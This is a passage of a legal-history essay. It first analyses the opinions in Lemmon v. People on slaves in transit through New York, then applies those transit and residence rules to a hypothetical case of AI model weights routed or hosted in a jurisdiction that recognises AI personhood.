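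Under his distinction, much depended on how the family travelled. If they had found a ship that stopped at New York on its way to Texas and had kept everyone aboard, he would probably have left the eight in slavery. Judge Read had made a similar distinction in Ohio, treating a steamboat at the Cincinnati landing differently from the shore.

### Wright's broader ground

Justice William Wright wrote that the Constitution left slavery entirely to the states, except for runaways. Congress therefore could not use its power over commerce to make New York admit slaves for any purpose. He quoted Taney, who had written in *Groves v. Slaughter*, a Mississippi case, that each state could decide whether to allow slaves within its limits "either for sale or for any other purpose", and that Congress could not control that decision.

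Wright also warned slaveholders that a federal power to protect slavery within the states would be dangerous to them. If the national government could interfere with people's status in favor of slavery, a later government might use the same power against it.

Unlike Denio, Wright would have freed the eight even if New York had had no statute on travellers. The state's policy was to suppress slavery, and he thought courts should not help to maintain it, even for strangers. If New York let a Virginia family through with its household servants, it would also have to let through a slave trader with a gang of people for sale, whatever disorder followed. But he thought state law would probably not free slaves aboard a ship that a storm had driven into New York waters.

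In Med's case, Shaw had been reluctant to claim that a visit changed anyone's status, but Wright wrote that New York's laws "transform the slave into a freeman" at the moment of arrival. The statute supported this by declaring that people in the same position as the eight "shall be free". Under *Strader*, a Virginia court could still have disagreed if any of them had gone back there.

Three judges, Davies, Bacon and Welles, joined Wright. Gordan calls *Lemmon* the strongest statement against slavery by any state's highest court before the Civil War, which fairly describes Wright's opinion. But only four of the eight judges supported that opinion, and Denio cast the fifth vote. No majority held that Congress lacked power to protect slaveholders in transit.

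### Clerke's dissent

Justice Clerke voted with the majority when the New York Supreme Court upheld Paine in 1857. Three years later, sitting on the higher court, he wrote that Paine's reasoning had "erroneously influenced" him. He still thought the legislature had meant to free travellers' slaves, but he objected that it had no power to free them. He also found it hard to see why it had wanted to. He suggested that people merely passing through could do New York no harm, and that letting them through would not add to the amount of slavery in the world.

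Clerke began with the purpose of the Union. The Articles of Confederation had guaranteed people free entry to and exit from every state, and had limited the states' power to stop them from removing property they had brought in. The Constitution's framers wanted "a more perfect Union", and Clerke thought it inconceivable that they had meant to make travel between the states less free than before.

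Clerke then answered Paine's argument from the law of nations. Paine had accepted that travellers could take their property across a foreign country, and had excluded slaves only because the law of nations did not recognize them as property. Clerke agreed that foreign countries could make that exception, but argued that the American states were bound more closely by the Constitution, which did recognize property in slaves. It counted three-fifths of the slave population when allotting seats in Congress and required the return of runaways. The Supreme Court had also declared in Dred Scott that the Constitution treated slaves as property. Clerke concluded that New York could abolish slavery for its own people but could not deny a Virginian's property in his slaves while he was passing through.

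Clerke also explained why the courts had to enforce this right. If one country mistreated another's travellers, the injured country could protest and ultimately go to war, but the American states had given up the right to make war on each other. He reasoned that a courtesy between nations had therefore become a binding obligation between states, which only the courts could enforce.

Clerke defended only a narrow right of transit. An owner who came to live in New York, or who stopped there on business "even for a brief period", submitted to the state's law and could lose his slaves. Only an owner who stayed no "moment longer than the exigencies of his journey require" was safe. By that test the Slaters would still have lost Med in Boston, since her visit was to last for months, but John Wheeler could probably have kept Jane Johnson during his few hours in Philadelphia. This limit avoided Denio's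 objection that a right of transit would let owners stay indefinitely. Clerke also wrote that citizens could cross another state "for business or pleasure", which left the limit not entirely clear, but he seems to have meant the purpose of the whole journey, not business done along the way.

The dissent's weakest point was its reliance on treating slaves as property everywhere in the Union. The Constitution could accept that Virginia law made people property in Virginia without requiring New York to agree. Wright pointed out that the Convention had replaced the word "legally" in a draft of the fugitive slave clause with a reference to the laws of the particular state under which a person owed service. Clerke dismissed the choice of words as a matter of taste. But he also quoted a passage from Taney's Dred Scott opinion that left each state "to deal with this race" as it thought right, which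 is hard to reconcile with a duty to let slaveholders bring slaves through.

His argument from the Articles of Confederation was also weaker than it looked. The Articles gave travellers the same trading privileges as a state's own inhabitants, subject to the same restrictions, and New York's inhabitants could not bring in slaves. The Articles also protected the removal of property to a state where the owner already lived, but the Lemmons were on their way to a new home. Wright also noted that the Constitution's clause on citizenship omitted the Articles' provisions on travel and trade.

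Chief Judge Comstock and Judge Selden dissented in a few sentences each, explaining that they had not had time to study the case properly. Comstock thought New York's law contrary to comity and justice, and was not prepared to say that it was constitutional. Selden called it "a gross violation of those principles of justice and comity" that should govern relations between the states, but was not ready to hold it void. Only Clerke concluded that the law was unconstitutional.

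The judges' differences are easiest to see by varying the facts. Some of these entries are inferences from their reasoning.

| How the enslaved person comes to New York | Denio | Wright and three others | Clerke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses its waters in a licensed ship without landing | Probably not free | Not decided | Not free |
| Lands because of a storm or accident | Probably not free | Probably not free | Not free |
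| Lands to change ships | Free | Free | Not free |
| Stops briefly while the owner does business | Free | Free | Free |

### The decision that people feared

Opponents of slavery had been predicting since the week of the Dred Scott decision that the U.S. Supreme Court would reverse the Lemmon ruling. On 9 March 1857 the *Albany Evening Journal*, which Gordan quotes, warned that the case was on its way to the Court, and that the justices would use it to rule "that slaves can lawfully be held in free States". New York's legislature resolved the next month that the state would not allow slavery "in any form, or under any pretence, or for any time". When O'Conor made his argument about commerce that October, newspapers predicted that the slave trade would soon return to New York. Abraham Lincoln gave the best-known warning in June 1858, when he said that another Supreme Court decision might forbid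 the states to exclude slavery.

There was some logic to this, since Taney had already protected slaveholders in the federal territories. He had relied partly on the due process guarantee, which then restrained only the federal government. To protect slaveholders against a state, the Court would have needed another part of the Constitution, and O'Conor had suggested two. Nelson had remarked that the Court would be ready to rule on transit when a case arose. All seven justices who had ruled against Scott were still on the bench when New York's judges decided *Lemmon*.

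The scope of such a ruling would have depended on which of O'Conor's arguments the Court accepted. A right based on commerce might have covered only people in transit, though that would have included slave traders and the people they were taking to market. A right based on the privileges of citizenship was more dangerous to the free states because, as Denio had shown, it had no natural limit in time. A right to change ships might have become a right to spend the summer, and eventually to settle.

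Historians have disagreed about how serious the danger was that the Supreme Court would force slavery on the free states. William Wiecek, whom Gordan considers the leading scholar on the subject, writes that "antislavery propagandists panicked" at the prospect, but he treats a reversal of *Lemmon* as a real possibility that only the war removed. Stephen Douglas, Lincoln's opponent in 1858, had ridiculed the idea that the justices would do this, and many later historians agreed with him. James McPherson, in *Battle Cry of Freedom* (1988), thought that Lincoln's fear was reasonable and that *Lemmon* could have become the next Dred Scott decision.

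A ruling for a limited right of passage seems quite plausible, given Nelson's remark and the refusal of three of New York's own eight judges to uphold the state's law. A ruling that let owners settle in New York with their slaves was less likely, because it would have been much harder to write. Taney would have had to abandon what he had said in *Groves v. Slaughter* about each state's power to keep slaves out, and to explain why Kentucky could decide the status of its residents in *Strader* but New York could not.

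According to Wiecek, the owner did appeal to the U.S. Supreme Court. The justices never decided the case. Virginia, which had paid for the litigation, left the Union in the spring of 1861, and the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in December 1865. After that no traveller could claim to own another person, and the Court had no occasion to decide whether a free state had been obliged to let slaveholders pass through with the people they enslaved.

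## Whether routing or hosting model weights could free an AI system

No jurisdiction appears to treat an AI system as a person whom a court could free, so moving one to another jurisdiction cannot currently free it. The old rules on transit and residence would matter only if some state or country recognized an AI system's claim to freedom while others did not. Companies would then have reason to study those rules, because they routinely copy model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, between computers in different places.

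### Personhood laws in late 2026

According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), US law does not recognize AI systems as persons with rights and duties of their own. The best-known exceptions abroad were symbolic. In 2017 Saudi Arabia gave "citizenship" to a robot named Sophia, and the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, dismisses these as publicity stunts. He thinks most legal systems could make an AI system a legal person, but that none has to and none should yet.

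Four American states have passed laws on AI personhood. Idaho's 2022 law, printed in Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), provides that AI "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". Utah followed in 2024, and Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2026) bars governmental entities from granting or recognizing legal personhood for AI, as well as for animals, plants, land and the weather.

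The other two laws only define terms, although AI Frontiers and Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, describe all four laws as bans. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, points out that North Dakota's legislators took the prohibition out of their bill before passing it in 2023. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* now just defines "person" for the state's code in a way that leaves out AI. Tennessee adopted a similar definition in April 2026, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. In those two states a judge could not read AI into a statute about persons, but might still have some room under judge-made law, as Shaw did when he freed Med without any statute on visiting slaveholders.

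Idaho's and Utah's laws differ in wording, which could matter to a system that had gained its freedom elsewhere. Idaho forbids anyone to grant personhood in the state, and a lawyer could argue that accepting a status granted in another state is not granting it. Utah also forbids recognizing personhood, much as Louisiana's act of 1846 barred claims based on time spent on free soil. If the system had won a judgment in another American state, Utah's courts would also have to consider the U.S. Constitution's full faith and credit clause.

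Twelve states have considered such bills since 2022, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, which summarizes a survey of them. Ohio's H.B. 469 would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them personhood. It would also stop them from marrying, owning property, running a company or bearing liability, according to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025). Oklahoma's House passed a bill in March 2026 by 94 votes to 2. In the newest proposal, a Democratic legislator in Kentucky wants to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026).

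Some sponsors give religious reasons, but many worry that companies will blame their software for harm. Oklahoma's sponsor said AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would" (quoted in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*). The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that none of these laws or bills expires or provides for a review of the science, and suggests making legislators renew them after ten years. The Nonhuman Rights Project (2025), which litigates for animals, has sued over Utah's law, arguing that it takes away the courts' power to develop the common law. The case was still pending in June 2026.

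Making AI systems legal persons would not necessarily free them. A company is a legal person, and its shareholders own it. Courts also treated enslaved people as persons when punishing them for crimes. Liebman cites *United States v. Amy* (1859), in which Chief Justice Taney held that an enslaved woman was a "person" under a federal law against stealing mail, and explained that a slave was both a person and property. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can separate. The rules from the freedom suits would apply only if that bundle included a right not to be owned or held.

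### One itinerary under five rules

Suppose jurisdiction B gives advanced AI systems that right, while jurisdiction A treats them as property. A company in A owns the one terabyte of weights for such a system. In early January 2027, it sends them from one data centre in A to another. Part of the route crosses B's network, where each packet spends a few milliseconds. The following week, a delivery service keeps a copy on a server in B for three days to speed up later downloads. From 1 February, another copy answers paying users from a data centre in B. The company deletes that copy on 21 July, after 170 days, uploads the weights to B again on 22 July, and removes them a month later. From then on, the system runs only in A.

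No published work appears to apply the American transit rules to model weights, so the results below are new inferences. They treat all copies of the weights as one claimant, which is doubtful.

| What happens in B | Pennsylvania, before 1847 | Missouri, after *Julia* | *Aves* | *Lemmon* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packets cross the network | Not free | Not free | Undecided | Probably not free |
| A server keeps a copy for three days | Not free | Uncertain | Nobody may hold it in B | Free |
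| A copy serves users for 170 days | Not free | Free | Nobody may hold it in B | Free |
| The company deletes it and uploads it a day later | Not free, unless the deletion was a fraud | Free | Nobody may hold it in B | Free |

Pennsylvania freed a visitor's slave after six months, and judges required those to be continuous calendar months. Six months from 1 February end on 1 August, so the company deletes its copy eleven days early, on 21 July. The upload on 22 July starts a new count, which the company ends after a month. If separate periods of service were added together, the system would reach the limit on about 2 August. If Mrs. Chambre's opponents had persuaded the court in 1794 to count lunar months, the system would have reached the limit on 19 July, two days before the deletion.

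The one-day gap looks like the "shuffling" that Justice Duncan thought might be a fraud. It would be much easier to arrange than Martha Washington's trip to Trenton, since the company could schedule the deletion in advance for every server it used. The company might still lose, because the exception covered travellers' domestic servants, and a system that answers thousands of paying customers is hardly a domestic servant. A company with its own data centre and staff in B might also count as a resident, as Pierce Butler did, in which case the system would be free from the start.

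Missouri's rule in Julia's case excused an owner only for an ordinary crossing or a delay caused by something like necessity. The January crossing is the usual way to move data, so it would not free the system. The three days on the server are harder to classify. Faster downloads are a convenience, which did not excuse Julia's owner. But McGirk also relied on the owner's treatment of Julia as a slave in Illinois, and a file in storage does no work. Serving paying users would free the system within a day or two if B had a rule like Illinois's against hiring.

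Under *Aves*, an owner who voluntarily brought someone to Massachusetts could not hold that person there, however short the stay. By the same rule, a judge in B could stop the company from deleting or withdrawing the stored copy. The company might reply that it never chose B, because the delivery service picked the server and automatic equipment picked the route. Shaw's decision about the boy on the brig *Carib*, whose owner had not chosen Boston either, would make that reply hard to defend. Shaw did not decide whether the rule applied to necessary passage, so the January crossing would remain in doubt.

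Under *Lemmon*, the outcome depended on whether people went ashore. Denio thought that a New York judge probably could not free people on a licensed ship that crossed the state's waters without landing them. The packets resemble that case. Weights that stop on a server before going on to another machine are closer to the Lemmons, who landed to change ships. If a broken cable had forced the stop, Denio and Wright would probably both have treated it like a landing in a storm. But Denio's exception for ships depended on federal law, so if A and B were separate countries with no treaty on the matter, B would not have that reason to let the packets pass.

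*Strader* concerns only the last part of the itinerary, so no step in B frees the system under that case. Once the system runs only in A, A's law decides whether its time in B counts. A court in A could follow Missouri's old rule and treat the system as free because of its work in B. It could instead follow Kentucky's rule and ask whether the company had sent the system to B to stay or only to visit. *Strader* would not help the company with a copy still in B.

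### Copies and their descendants

When Ann's owner took her to Illinois, she was no longer in Kentucky. The company's weights, by contrast, stay in A, and a copy goes to B. Before counting any days, a court would have to decide whether the claimant was one copy or the whole system.

If each copy is a separate claimant, the copy uploaded on 22 July has never been in B before. Pennsylvania's six months would then start again, and B would not need to decide whether the company had committed fraud. The company would also lose little if the copy were freed, because it would still have an identical system in A, whereas the Lemmons had no duplicates in Virginia of the eight people they lost. But deleting a copy would be more serious, because it would destroy the claimant. B would have to decide whether deletion resembles taking someone home, killing them, or neither, given that an identical copy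 survives.

If all the copies are one claimant, three days on a server in B could free the system everywhere, even on machines that never had any connection with B. A's courts would almost certainly reject that result, and they could do so under *Strader*.

The rule that a child took the mother's status suggests a position between these two. By analogy, a copy made from a freed copy would be free, and a copy made from the original in A would not. The status of the system that finally runs in A would then depend on which file the company had copied. The two files would be identical, so nobody could tell by examining them which one had been copied. The company's own records might be the only evidence, and a company that foresaw the problem would make its copies from the original.

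Critics of AI personhood see the ease of copying as a reason not to grant it. Hoel and Aguirre argue that natural personhood requires a single, enduring subject of experience, and that today's leading systems are too swarm-like to fit well even if they are conscious. AI Frontiers, which opposes the bans, accepts that a company able to create persons by copying files could create many voters. This objection is strong, but it is a reason against giving AI systems the vote, and a right not to be owned need not include a right to vote.

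### Storage, encryption and data in transit

Each packet crosses B in milliseconds, but a one-terabyte file takes about thirteen minutes to send at ten gigabits a second. If each packet spends five milliseconds in B, only about six megabytes of the file, less than a thousandth of one percent, are there at any moment. A judge could therefore reasonably hold that the system was never in B.

The same difficulty arises when a company divides a model between machines. If half of the weights are in A and half in B, neither half can answer a question alone. A court could consider where most of the file was, where the user was, or who could turn the system off. Companies could easily evade any of these tests once they knew which one applied. Steamboats at Cincinnati raised a simpler version of the problem, which Judge Read avoided by asking what a boat was doing there.

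Encryption also makes it less clear what counts as presence in B. If the only key is in A, nobody in B can run the copy, and B's judges could not release it in any useful sense. Even an unencrypted file does nothing until someone loads it onto a machine. An enslaved person asleep at an inn was still a person, but a stored file may have no claim if B protects AI systems because they may have experiences while running. B would then ignore the three days on the server and start counting on 1 February. If B instead protects the system because someone could run it, storage would count, including storage of backups.

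The law already distinguishes data that passes through a place from data that stays there. Section 512 of the U.S. Copyright Act protects network operators from damages over infringing material that passes through their systems. One condition is that they keep copies no longer than is "reasonably necessary for the transmission, routing, or provision of connections". Separate provisions set other conditions for caching and longer-term hosting. These categories roughly match the stages of the itinerary, and the test for transit is close to McGirk's because both depend on what the journey requires.

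Under the U.S. Export Administration Regulations, sending unclassified software abroad or storing it there is not an export if the owner has encrypted it end to end to a set standard and does not intentionally store it in certain listed countries. A note to the rule adds that data in transit over the internet does not count as stored. By that approach, an encrypted copy on a server in B would have no legal effect until someone there could read it.

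These rules give B's legislature workable definitions, but they are poor authority for a judge. Congress wanted to protect network operators from liability for their users' conduct, and the export rules are meant to keep technology from particular governments. Neither purpose concerns any interests the data itself might have. A legislature that thought AI systems had such interests might well decide, as New York did in 1841, that passing through should be enough to free them.

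### Bringing the claim

Enslaved people often relied on someone else to apply to a judge for them. An AI system that serves users could perhaps ask one of them for help, but a stored copy could not ask anyone.

Recent attempts to use habeas corpus for animals have failed in the United States. Liebman lists decisions from 2014 to 2025 in which courts in New York, Connecticut and Colorado refused it to chimpanzees or elephants because they were not persons. According to Chesterman, judges in the chimpanzee litigation reasoned that rights presuppose duties, and critics replied that infants have rights without duties. B's law would remove the personhood obstacle. The claim would still have to name the correct holder, who might be the company or the business that rented it the servers. Vincent lost his first suit in St. Louis because he named the wrong holder.

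The claim would also have to identify the copy, by its server and perhaps a digital fingerprint. The server's records would matter more, because identical copies have identical fingerprints. Hoel and Aguirre want AI systems registered so that people cannot use them to escape liability, and a register would also help identify the copy. Speed would be a greater problem than in Missouri, where an owner had to move a person out of the court's reach. The company could delete its copy in seconds, so a judge would need to forbid deletion before the company learned of the case.

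If B followed Shaw, the judge might also ask what the system wanted. But Shaw disregarded Anson's wishes because a small child clings to the people he knows, and that reason would apply even more strongly to a system whose owner had trained its preferences. The system might also give different answers if the judge asked it repeatedly. A court could appoint a guardian, as one did for Med and as some countries have done for rivers. The guardian would need money to pay for the machines and electricity that a freed system would still need.

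Slaveholders lost valuable property when a court freed someone, but a company facing damages for what its system had done might want the claim to succeed so that it could disown the system. Southern judges treated moving to a free state as an owner's voluntary act of emancipation. If B did the same, a company could route a troublesome copy through B and announce that the copy was now responsible for itself. Chesterman has a similar worry about electronic persons with no assets, since ordering them to pay damages would achieve nothing. B could prevent this by keeping the former owner liable, which would fit what many sponsors of the American bans say they want.

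### The comparison with slavery

Several writers have used the law of slavery to think about AI, though for other purposes. Chesterman describes how Andrew Katz and Ugo Pagallo drew on the Roman *peculium*, a fund that let a slave do business although he was not a legal person. Pagallo called it a sort of "proto-limited liability company". The model appeals for AI because a machine could trade while its owner risked only the fund. Chesterman finds the idea creative but observes that legislatures can already create such structures, and that long-abandoned slave law is not the best argument for them.

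*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) is the closest work to the question of transit. It argues that treating slaves as partly persons and partly property weakened Roman and early American law, and that future AI systems could cause similar confusion and new conflicts between the laws of different places. The long disagreement between free-state and slave-state courts supports the point about conflicting laws.

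An opinion piece in Salon (2025) suggests that activists could learn from the abolitionists and present AI "enslavement" as morally unacceptable. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) argue in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* that machines are not the kinds of things to which anyone can grant or deny rights. Chesterman warns that equating AI with oppressed people risks trivializing what human rights movements achieved, and blurs the difference between feeling something and simulating it.

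For now, the critics are right about the moral comparison. Nobody needed a theory of consciousness to know that Med could suffer from losing her mother, and the lawyers in her case disputed only what the law allowed. With AI, the main dispute is whether there is anyone to free. The Regulatory Review cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 percent that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within ten years. That chance is too high to ignore, but far too low to justify treating the hosting of AI systems as slavery.

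The objection has less force against borrowing the rules on transit. Legislatures can create legal persons for practical reasons, as they do with companies, so B might pass its law even if Birhane and her co-authors are right about machines. Its neighbours would then have to decide how far to respect that law, whatever anyone thought of the comparison. Lawyers could turn to the rules on foreign companies and foreign marriages, which don't carry the history of slavery. But those rules offer much less guidance on how an hour, a night or six months in a place affects someone's status, because people have seldom had reason to dispute it.
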